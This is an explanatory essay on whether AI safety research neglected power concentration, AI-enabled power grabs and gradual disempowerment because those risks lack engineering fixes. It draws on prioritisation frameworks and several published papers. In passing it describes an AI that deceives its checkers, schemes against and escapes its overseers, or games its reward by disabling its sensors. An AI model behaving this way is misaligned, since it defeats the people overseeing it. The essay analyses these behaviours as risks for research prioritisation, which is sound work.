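# Power concentration and gradual disempowerment as AI risks neglected for want of technical fixes

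## What are the risks in question, and what is a tractability filter?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, but they disagree about which dangers deserve the most work. The dangers range from a chatbot helping a criminal to machines escaping human control. Two of them concern how power is shared among people. AI might let a small group take over a country, or it might slowly take away most people's influence over the economy, the state and culture without anybody planning it. Some researchers think the field has given these two dangers too little attention because engineering offers no obvious solution to them, and some say the same of the deliberate misuse of AI. Others answer that the dangers are too vague to work on.

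### The risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In a mild case, an assistant gives confident answers that pass a human check, although the system in some sense knows they are false. That example comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In more serious cases, a system schemes against its overseers and escapes their control.

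Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, as when a hacker uses one to help attack a power station. Shah and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring that the user act against the developer's intent. Their definition excludes any harm the developer intends.

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any single person or system intending it. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, compares this to fossil fuels, which heat the climate even though engines run as designed and drivers only want to get to work. The idea goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse led analysts to look only at the last step before the harm, where a person abused the technology or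 a system failed. In one of their examples, if AI let states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, each might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could then start without any AI system malfunctioning, being misused, or perhaps even taking part in the fighting.

Power concentration means that a small group of people gains large, unchecked power over everyone else, here by means of AI. Such a group is usually constrained by its need for other people's cooperation. Amazon takes about 1.5 million workers to run, and each of them can refuse an order or leave. An owner whose workforce consisted of AI systems would not need to persuade anyone. This comparison comes from *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. The profile's concern is that a handful of people could make all the important decisions about the future,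 a concentration of power far beyond present inequality. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue today, has revenue equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output. Milder shifts of power towards technology companies are already visible. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the response to Australia's February 2021 proposal to make online platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search service.

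An AI-enabled power grab is a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of power by people who use AI. If the target is a state, the grab is a coup. Today, a president who orders the army to close parliament depends on officers who might refuse. If machines did the soldiers' work, and their makers had trained them to obey the president instead of the law, the president would no longer face that risk. Even a successful grab might not produce extreme power concentration, as 80,000 Hours points out, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. Power can also concentrate without a grab, for instance if one AI developer grows so rich that governments can no longer constrain it.

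Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement, without any coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which named the idea, uses a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, and the customer mostly has money because other people need the customer's work. The worry is that once nobody needs that work, the customer will lose the income that pays for the coffee. A government would likewise stop depending on its citizens' earnings if it came to live on taxes from AI profits.

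### Who intends the harm, and who keeps power

Two questions help to tell these risks apart: whether anyone intends the harm, and whether some people keep power or everyone loses it.

| Risk | Does anyone intend the harm? | Who holds power if the worst happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | No person does; the AI system has the wrong aims | The AI system |
| Misuse | Yes, the user | No one in particular; the harm lies in the damage |
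| Structural risk | No | It varies with the case |
| Power concentration | Sometimes | A small group of people |
| AI-enabled power grab | Yes, the people who seize power | A small group of people |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Possibly no human being |

Whether anyone intends harm determines which remedies make sense. If someone does, others can deny that person access, watch for attempts and punish them. If no one does, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce the danger. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The remedies in such cases are laws, norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour at once.

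Real risks do not divide as cleanly as the table suggests, because an accident can have a structural cause. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person although its sensors had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. For such reasons, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and warns that on this reading it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Anyone who wants to show that researchers neglect structural risk must first define what counts as working on it.

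The distinction between power concentration and gradual disempowerment is also blurry. In power concentration, as 80,000 Hours uses the term, some people hold power even in the extreme case, while gradual disempowerment may end with AI systems holding all of it. But the same forces could drive both. If automation takes away most people's bargaining power but not that of its owners, a very small group ends up ruling without anyone having planned it.

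A well-known classification by Shah and colleagues sorts AI dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but it does not cover the head of an AI company using the company's own system to take over a government. The system would be doing what its developer wanted, so this would be neither misuse nor misalignment on their definitions. It would not be a mistake, which they define as harm that the AI system did not foresee, and it would hardly be structural, since a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. They acknowledge that the four areas are not exhaustive, but the missing case is an example of a risk that critics call neglected.

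### How funders and researchers compare problems

Many funders and researchers who want to do the most good with limited money compare problems by three factors. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving calls them importance, neglectedness and tractability in *Strategic Cause Selection*, and 80,000 Hours calls them scale, neglectedness and solvability in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*.

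Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives relative to its size. It is a reason to work on a problem because the first people to do so can take the easiest opportunities. If two problems are equally large and one receives ten times the resources, 80,000 Hours estimates that progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. The attention a problem receives is only loosely related to its size. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times the research funding.

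Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra work can be expected to solve. One way to estimate it is to ask how much of the problem would go away if the world doubled its effort. Tractability is the most uncertain of the three criteria. Coefficient Giving now places less weight on it than in its early years, and much more on importance, because a field that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites the campaign to allow more house-building in American cities, which it backed early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California.

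The factors roughly multiply, so a problem that is weak on one can still rank highly if it is strong enough on the others. 80,000 Hours says that a very big and neglected problem may be worth tackling even if it seems hard to solve.

### A weight or a filter

Used this way, tractability is a weight. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but might solve only another 1 per cent where it is slow. A problem that is hard to solve gets a low score, but not zero, so its size can make up for the low score.

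A tractability filter is the practice of dropping problems that look hard to solve without first weighing their scale and neglectedness. It works like an employer who discards every application from someone without a degree, instead of counting a degree as one factor alongside experience and references. That employer may reject the best candidate and never find out, because nobody read the application. Similarly, a problem that fails the filter is excluded however large it is, because its scale is never assessed.

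Critics of AI safety have a narrower filter in mind, based on technical tractability. A problem is technically tractable if research and engineering on AI systems can make progress on it, as opposed to law, politics or institutional change. This filter would remove a problem that a good statute could fix but no change to an AI system could.

Shah and colleagues come close to a published example of a tractability filter. They exclude structural risks from their strategy because each tends to need its own approach, and because an AI developer can do much less about dangers that call for new norms or institutions. They do not first estimate how much harm structural risks might cause. They also exclude mistakes, but on a judgement about scale, which is that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely.

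The exclusion has a fair defence. Their document is a company's plan for technical research, and a company can leave to governments what governments do better without thinking it unimportant. They call technical solutions only half of the picture, and they expect some of their methods to help regulators. So the exclusion is evidence about how one laboratory divides up the work. It would filter the whole field only if other groups excluded the same problems and nobody else worked on them.

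A tractability filter can also arise without anyone choosing it. Coefficient Giving first looks briefly at a problem, including what anyone could do about it, and investigates further only if the problem seems promising. Even an organisation whose stated method is to weigh all three factors could therefore reject a risk with no known remedy at that stage, before carefully studying its scale.

Weighing tractability can also keep a hard problem under consideration. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems, though it says the problem's tractability is hard to judge because so few people have tried to address it. The organization is more hesitant in *Gradual disempowerment*, where it describes the best interventions as unclear but still calls for more people to study the question.

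### The charge and the reply

Critics say that AI safety researchers chose their problems largely by how well engineering could solve them, and that the field therefore did too little work on power grabs, gradual disempowerment and misuse, however large those risks might be.

This charge combines two claims, that the risks were neglected and that a preference for technical problems caused the neglect. As early as 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe made something like the first claim but not the second, warning that AI policy initiatives might address too few of the problems and consider too few of the possible remedies. They were writing about policy, and part of their explanation was that social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, which has nothing to do with a filter. The three risks are also not equally neglected. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the danger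 of power concentration and, as of September 2025, of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues, who think gradual disempowerment is overlooked, say that most work on existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is based on two scenarios, deliberate misuse and a sudden takeover by misaligned systems.

One objection to working on these risks is that they are too diffuse to act on. A researcher can test whether a model will help to build a weapon, but it is much less clear what practical steps anyone should take against declining human influence. 80,000 Hours lists among the reasons for doubt that gradual disempowerment may have no good solutions, and that capable AI may help people to solve it anyway if they avoid the other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues, who originated the idea, also write that no one has a concrete, plausible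 plan for stopping the process. New norms and institutions are hard to establish too. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them.

The reply is weaker for power grabs, because 80,000 Hours can already name fairly definite measures against them, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and tightening security at the companies that build them. It is strongest for gradual disempowerment, where no one is plotting to take power. Even there, the lack of a plan is weak evidence that no plan could work, since a problem that hardly anyone has studied would have few plans whether or not it could be solved.

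## How did AI safety research come to favour problems with technical fixes?

Researchers who leave a risk out of their plans may think it is unimportant, that nothing can solve it, or that someone else should deal with it. Only the second reason is a tractability filter, though the third can conceal one if engineers pass a problem on because engineering cannot help. Several documents from 2016 to 2025 explain why some prominent researchers chose the problems they did, but they are too few to show how the whole field chose.

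### Problems ready for experiment

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and made the discussion speculative and imprecise. The paper instead described five problems that researchers could study in the AI systems of the time.

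"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its vision if its makers reward it for seeing no mess. Its makers cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional checks which stray objects are rubbish and which belong to someone. While learning, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits that are safe in an office could be dangerous in a factory. The paper suggested experiments for each problem.

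"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. The first criterion explicitly favours technical tractability, but the paper applied it only to accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems. It mainly excluded other work on misalignment, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the paper described as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. Power grabs and misuse were not judged by this criterion because the paper covered only accidents.

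Amodei and colleagues left some subjects to other people but wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. Their list of related problems includes "abuse", which this report calls misuse, with the example of a criminal who trains a hacking system to break into a website. It also includes predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. They credited research on all these topics with "both urgency and great promise", so they did not set them aside as unimportant or unsolvable. The list does not mention power concentration by name.

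The vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may matter more than its list of problems. The paper noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. Under that definition, research on coups or workers' loss of bargaining power falls outside the field, even if nobody has decided that it is less important.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats power as something to measure in a machine. To prevent side effects, it suggests penalising an AI system for having too much influence over its surroundings. One possible measure is "empowerment", the maximum of I(A; S), where I is the information that the system's possible future actions (A) and its future state (S) carry about each other. A robot locked in a small room has low empowerment, and a robot with a key has more. The measure can badly understate influence, because the choice of whether to press a button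 that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested looking for better variants. Researchers can start on that task with a simulated robot, but they have no comparable experiment for deciding who should control the button.

### Why accidents and misuse left little room for structure

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach by 2019. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm. This focus also affects which remedies analysts consider. They respond to misuse by trying to deter the culprit or restrict the dangerous technology, and to accidents by looking for more careful engineers or more reliable systems. Neither category gives them much reason to ask what pressures people were under.

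Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the gap with the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railways contributed to its outbreak because their interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, so an engineer whose job was to prevent train crashes would have had no reason to notice the danger.

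The categories also influenced who joined the discussion. People worried about misuse sought lessons from fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can heal or harm, and people worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add historians and social scientists, many of whom study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone wanting them. If they are right, structural risks received little attention partly because few of the people involved had the training to recognise them. This could have happened without anyone considering these risks and rejecting them as intractable.

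One reader commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* raised another gap in the scheme, harm caused by negligence, which is unintended but hard to call an accident.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural risks were hard to reduce. Within a country, they wrote, regulators often lack money and expertise, and between countries there is no authority that can impose a solution. They concluded that people should start early, before a crisis forces them to negotiate about the problem and the procedure at once. As precedents, they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, governments held off the destabilising or unintended effects of a technology, at least for a time.

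Some of this work was meant to belong to a separate field. The AI governance research agenda written mainly by Dafoe has one part on the political dynamics between firms, governments, researchers and the public, and another on the institutions that would ideally govern the arrival of advanced AI. Having a separate field gave engineers a better reason to regard politics as someone else's job, provided the field had enough people to do it.

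The early focus on misalignment also has an explanation that has little to do with tractability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that much of the literature on existential risk from AI began by assuming hypothetical machines with at least human-level general intelligence. To someone who expects machines to become far more capable than any person, controlling them is the main problem, however difficult. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. A researcher who accepts that figure has chosen misalignment for its scale. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen associate the study of structural risk with other pictures of the future, in which AI is a collection of many interacting services or a general-purpose technology like electricity.

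### What more research could achieve

The preference for technical problems can also be defended in principle. Aligning an AI system may be extremely hard, but it is at least partly a research problem, so enough research would probably solve it. Research may not be able to solve some structural problems. If the only way to avoid a dangerous arms race were to build international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, research alone would not be enough, because governments could understand the solution and still refuse to adopt it.

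This argument can hold even if structural risks are large, and they matter more, relative to misalignment, if AI progresses gradually. To take invented numbers, suppose that structural risks are three times as large as the risk from misalignment, but that a year of extra work would remove 1% of the misalignment risk and only 0.1% of the structural risks. The year would then prevent more than three times as much harm if spent on misalignment. A researcher could reasonably choose to work on misalignment even if she considers it the less likely disaster.

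But the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, and researchers know least about tractability. If the extra year removed half as large a share of the structural risks as of the technical ones, the structural risks would be the better choice. The argument is also only about research effort. Legislation, diplomacy and campaigning might make progress on a problem that research alone cannot solve, so at most the argument justifies engineers leaving such problems to people with other skills.

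### Scores for a list already narrowed

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for machine learning researchers who want to reduce existential risk. It went further than most by rating twelve research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a problem is more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks (standard tests of performance) and researchers are improving their results on them.

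Judging problems by their tractability favours engineering. A benchmark can measure how often an image classifier makes mistakes, but it is much harder to design one for how well a constitution would withstand a coup. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that good datasets and benchmarks can make a research goal tractable and attract a large community to it. A problem may therefore score low partly because nobody has yet done this preparatory work.

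| Research problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans (hidden harmful behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
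| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for improving epistemics (leaders' judgement) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adversarial robustness means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Cooperative AI means making them better at cooperating with people and with each other, including in situations where everyone is stuck with a bad outcome. Both receive the top score for importance. Cooperative AI looks harder, scoring one for tractability against two for adversarial robustness, but it is also much more neglected, scoring three against one. Multiplying the three scores gives nine for cooperative AI and six for adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not multiply them, and they call the scores rough estimates, so the exact ranking means little. But low tractability scores did not keep cooperative AI, transparency or value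 clarification off the list of twelve problems, where tractability is one of three factors to weigh.

They had already excluded some problems when they decided what to score. A forum version of the list, which Hendrycks co-wrote, limits it to problems that are "amenable to empirical ML [machine learning] research" and that researchers can study without also making AI more capable in general. Under this rule, a problem that requires a new law would not be scored.

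No row covers power held by people. The closest in name is power aversion, but this means discouraging AI systems from gaining more power than they need. The forum version gives it two points for tractability because almost nobody had worked on it, which left many easy opportunities. The listed criticisms include the questions of which military would want such a system without international coordination, and who would want to limit their own power at all. The forum version therefore treats the human desire for power as an obstacle to a technical fix, although that desire could have been a research problem in its own right.

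Hendrycks and Mazeika knew about the risks missing from the table. In an appendix they describe "value lock-in", in which fewer and fewer people have access to the most powerful AI and a regime might use it to impose its values through surveillance and censorship. They also describe "enfeeblement", in which organisations hand control to AI systems to keep up with the pace of change and people become economically irrelevant. Value lock-in resembles power concentration, and enfeeblement resembles gradual disempowerment, though they described it about three years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. They listed both among hazards that contribute to existential risk, so they almost certainly thought them important.

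But the remedies Hendrycks and Mazeika propose are almost all research on AI systems. Against lock-in, they suggest systems that take several human values into account and allow for moral uncertainty. Against enfeeblement, they suggest, among other things, power-averse systems that would keep people in control. These could help if the developer wants them, but a ruler trying to entrench himself would have no reason to train his systems that way. On weapons, they say that policy work could also reduce the danger but that it is outside the scope of their document. They left politics to others, though they were fairly hopeful about what technical work could do.

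### Sorting risks by their remedies

Shah and colleagues grouped AI risks so that those in each group would call for similar remedies. In misuse, the adversary is a user, whose access a developer can restrict. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which a developer can train differently and monitor. Structural risks are harms that changing one person's behaviour, or improving one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The strategy that Shah and colleagues wrote for Google DeepMind leaves these risks out of scope.

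This is a sensible way to organise engineering work, but it makes structural risk a category for whatever is left over. Shah and colleagues' examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. They exclude the category partly because a single technical solution is unlikely to address all or most of it. That is surely true, but largely because the category groups such different problems together. It does not show that any one of them is intractable.

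A stronger reason for leaving the matter to others is that deciding what counts as a solution may require a political discussion among many groups. If an AI company decided by itself how much influence citizens should keep over their government, it would be exercising the kind of power that worries its critics.

Shah and colleagues also write that structural harms, unlike mistakes, have causes that extend over long enough periods to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This is hard to reconcile with other assumptions in their strategy. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that AI systems that automate research could then speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice problems and react. If that happened, the economy might change faster than legislatures could respond.

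Because they expect rapid progress, Shah and colleagues also concentrate on technical measures that developers can easily add to current methods, since these may be needed soon, and they give priority to areas with empirical support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* showed a similar preference in 2016, but its aim was to make a speculative discussion precise, whereas the 2025 plan aims to have measures ready in time. The plan's focus also excludes some technical research, such as slower projects that apply formal mathematical methods to AI, though Shah and colleagues say these deserve investment.

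They call structural risks serious, though they leave open whether every example would count as severe harm, and they describe governance as "equally if not more important" than technical work. They argue that better alignment techniques would at least make solutions easier to carry out, for instance by letting regulators hold AI systems to standards that are hard to specify precisely. But they mostly regard the problem as someone else's job because they think a developer can do little about it, which is partly a judgement about technical tractability.

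Unfamiliarity cannot explain the decision. Dafoe, who had called for a structural perspective in 2019, co-wrote the paper. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, wrote in an earlier discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggested to him a problem for which no specific person or organisation was to blame. Such a problem also has no one obviously responsible for solving it. Shah and colleagues end their discussion of structural risks by leaving the search for solutions to future work, without naming anyone to do it.

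## Does a tractability filter explain the neglect, and was it a mistake?

Whether a tractability filter explains the neglect is a separate question from whether it was a mistake, since it could be a bad rule that few researchers followed or a common habit that did little harm. Arithmetic can show when the rule leads to bad choices. To tell whether researchers followed it, we need to know why they ignored certain risks, and the evidence on that is mostly testimony from a few people.

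### What one more worker achieves

A funder comparing two problems can ask where one more worker would do the most good. The answer depends on how quickly progress slows as more people join. Analysts often assume logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem. Growing from 10 people to 20 then achieves as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. In a series on prioritising research, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that this assumption is often reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is.

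Let S be the scale of a problem, k its tractability and r the number of people already working on it. Under logarithmic returns, total progress is S × k × log(r) plus a constant, and one more worker adds approximately

S × k / r

If k is 0.10, increasing the workforce by 1 per cent solves about another 0.1 per cent of the problem, and doubling it solves about another 7 per cent. The following example uses invented numbers.

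| | Scale (S) | Tractability (k) | People at work (r) | Value of one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Problem B | 60 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.04 |

Problem B is smaller than problem A and five times harder, but one more worker achieves four times as much on B because so few people work on it. A funder who ignored every problem with k below 0.05 would discard B and send the worker to A.

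B loses its advantage if its k is below 0.005, because an extra worker then adds less than the 0.01 they would add to A. To justify dropping B, the funder would have to show that it is more than four times harder than estimated, not just harder than A. B also becomes less attractive as people join it, and once it has 120 workers, one more adds only 0.01. If someone could reassign all 1,030 people in the example, the best split would put about 920 on A and 110 on B. That would more than triple the number of people on B, but almost nine-tenths of the workforce would still be on A. Showing that a filter was a mistake therefore doesn't show that most researchers should change subject.

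The example also assumes that any worker is equally useful on either problem. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that work on gradual disempowerment may need somewhat different skills from work on AI systems that turn on their overseers. An engineer who excels at testing models might contribute little to a study of how states lose their reasons to serve citizens. This weakens the case for moving engineers to the neglected problem, but not for hiring political scientists to work on it.

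B would rank below A only if it were more than twenty times less tractable, and gaps that large may be uncommon. Thomas Kwa argued in 2022, in a post listed in the EA Forum's *Tractability* entry, that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability under certain assumptions. He starts with a problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if the world doubles its effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for the same chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. By contrast, the scales that 80,000 Hours uses span eight orders of magnitude for a problem's size and six for its neglectedness. If Kwa is right, filtering by tractability means selecting problems by the factor that usually varies least.

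Kwa allows for exceptions. Physicists do not work on teleportation, because it may be impossible and nobody knows where to begin. Nobody has a plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so it may be hopeless in the same way. One reader replied to Kwa that attempts to change the long-term course of human culture might differ in tractability by a factor of a million. Gradual disempowerment is partly a problem of that kind. Another reader had looked for ways to help people adapt to extreme heat but gave up on it as an area for donations after finding no organisation to fund, so the neglect was itself an obstacle.

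Returns may not be logarithmic either. The Global Priorities Project, which published Cotton-Barratt's series, considers a job that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable one that requires 1,000 units of effort. Anyone who stops before 1,000 units is certain to fail, however easy the unknown part is. A treaty on military AI might be such a job, because a clever draft achieves little until governments have paid for negotiators and inspectors.

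### When no one knows how hard the problem is

Any value of k for gradual disempowerment is a guess, and when the plausible values span a wide range, the problem can be more worth working on than the most likely value suggests. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that if the scale and the number of workers are known, only the average of the possible values of k matters. Suppose problem B has a 90% chance of being almost hopeless, with k at 0.001, and a 10% chance of being as tractable as A, with k at 0.10. The average is about 0.011, so one more worker on B is worth about 0.022, still twice as much as one more on A. A funder who used only the most likely value would drop B, because 0.001 is far below the break-even point.

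Working on a problem can also show how hard it is. Suppose a few early researchers find out whether B is tractable. The next worker can then join B and add 0.2 if it is, or go to A and add 0.01 if it isn't. That worker adds 0.029 on average, compared with 0.022 for committing to B without knowing. With a filter, nobody would find out. The benefit is smaller if early work reveals little, which is a real danger with political problems. Ten years of failed proposals for sharing the profits of AI might mean that no proposal can work, or only that parliaments were not ready for them.

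In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that people who refuse to guess how hard a problem is still have to choose what to work on, so they judge difficulty implicitly and may be mistaken. Quickly checking tractability is a sensible way to save time, provided that someone returns to the large problems that failed the check.

Uncertainty counts against a problem if only a complete solution has any value. Proving 99 of the 100 steps of a theorem may be worth little if nobody finds the last one. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* models this by supposing that the effort needed lies somewhere between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely. If other people will supply an effort of z₀, and newcomers raise the total to z₁, the chance of success rises by

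log(z₁/z₀) / log(y/x)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that newcomers double the total effort from 100 person-years to 200. If the problem needs between 10 and 1,000 person-years, they add about 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If it needs between 1 and 10,000, they add only about 7.5. Someone who was sure it needed 150 would think the newcomers raised the chance from 0 to 100%. The model only partly fits power grabs, because a law that makes a coup harder is valuable even if it does not make one impossible.

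A more serious difficulty for critics is that scale and tractability may be linked. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with a closed box that holds, depending on a coin toss, either a practically impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of solving the puzzle (about one half) would wrongly value the attempt at $250.

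Gradual disempowerment could also be easiest to address where it is least dangerous. Researchers can help if governments adapt easily to an economy without human workers, but in that case the danger was never very large. The danger is enormous if governments stop responding to citizens, but officials may then not read a report on how to fix the problem. Multiplying the problem's average scale by its average tractability would then overstate the value of working on it. This inverse relation between scale and tractability may be weaker for power grabs, because a company can check its models for secret loyalties while it is still answerable to courts and employees.

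The value of effort also depends on why an outcome is uncertain. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a city bill, each with even odds of success. In the first city, the council members are undecided and may listen to their constituents. In the second, the mayor has probably made a decision that most of the council will follow, but the campaigners don't know what it is. Campaigning is likely to matter more in the first city. People who think competition between firms and states has already settled humanity's future see a situation like the second, so they have a reason to work on other problems even if they consider the danger large.

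Tractability also depends on the method. Michael Dickens argues in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) that direct research will not solve misuse, gradual disempowerment and several other problems if AI transforms the world within a decade. He compares them to philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and says that failing to solve even one of the problems could be catastrophic. He does not recommend ignoring them, and considers four other approaches: looking for research that would help with all of them at once, pausing AI development, using human-level AI to work on them before anyone builds something more powerful, and steering advanced AI towards solving them itself. He prefers a pause, though he doubts that it is achievable or would necessarily help.

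### Why people turned away from gradual disempowerment

Even if filtering risks by tractability would be a mistake, people may not have done it. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain the neglect on the forum LessWrong in February 2025, after about a year and a half of conversations on the subject. He was puzzled that intelligent people who readily discussed other existential risks from AI kept avoiding his central argument.

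Kulveit called one pattern of response a shell game. When he said that automation could remove people's economic power, people answered that the state would redistribute the wealth. When he said that a state might care less about citizens whose taxes it no longer needed, they answered that culture and democratic institutions would restrain it. When he said that culture might also drift away from human interests, they turned back to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems serve people partly because they depend on people, so AI could weaken all of them at once. Kulveit met this response especially often among specialists in one of the three systems.

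Kulveit also describes a flinch, in which people's attention shifts to something more familiar. A researcher might agree that AI could make human work less valuable and then want to discuss whether machines will ever give better massages. Others decided that he was retelling a well-known story about several competing AI systems. Alignment researchers often said that either aligned AI systems would solve the problem later or humanity was doomed anyway. Kulveit replied that the most capable systems would probably belong to a company or a government, not to each citizen, and that weaker AI would already have changed those institutions' goals.

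Kulveit's last explanation is about incentives. The AI companies grew out of worries about technical dangers and about who controls the technology, and a researcher there gains little by asking whether people will keep any influence if everything works as planned. As an example, Kulveit cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kulveit found it fairly detailed on progress in biology but vague on what happens once the human economy is obsolete. Researchers outside the companies also advance their careers and win grants more easily by following established ways of thinking about AI. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and it is hard to persuade a funder to support a proposal that crosses several disciplines.

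This is one author's impression of how people received his own idea. He does not say how many people he spoke to or how many engaged with the argument. He stresses that his co-authors had not agreed on the account, and he says he does not know what is really going on. Only part of what he describes is a tractability filter. Someone who expects the state to handle redistribution thinks somebody else can solve the problem, while someone who expects future AI to handle it may think the problem is solvable later. Only his point about incentives clearly involves tractability, since he thinks institutions influence which problems feel tractable to the people who work in them.

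Duvenaud's experience is better evidence that the problem is neglected than of why. Over two years he asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like in detail. He found that most had hardly thought about it. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist published by the researcher Sam Bowman, which barely mentioned power, the state or the role of humans. The people he asked may have judged the question intractable, but they may equally have been busy or assumed it was someone else's job.

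### Simpler explanations

Readers who replied to Kulveit thought his explanation was too psychological. One had read only the summary and stopped because the scenario seemed unlikely. They expected AI to advance faster than the paper supposed, power to end up in fewer hands, and alignment to be hard whatever the goal. People with such views would neglect gradual disempowerment even if it were easy to work on, because they would score it low on scale. History may create a similar prejudice. Another reader noted that people have often wrongly predicted that machines would make workers redundant, so anyone who says that this time is different has to overcome a reasonable suspicion.

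People can also read the paper carefully and still disagree with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper's point that culture has so far had to keep people productive and alive, but concludes that these paths to disempowerment depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

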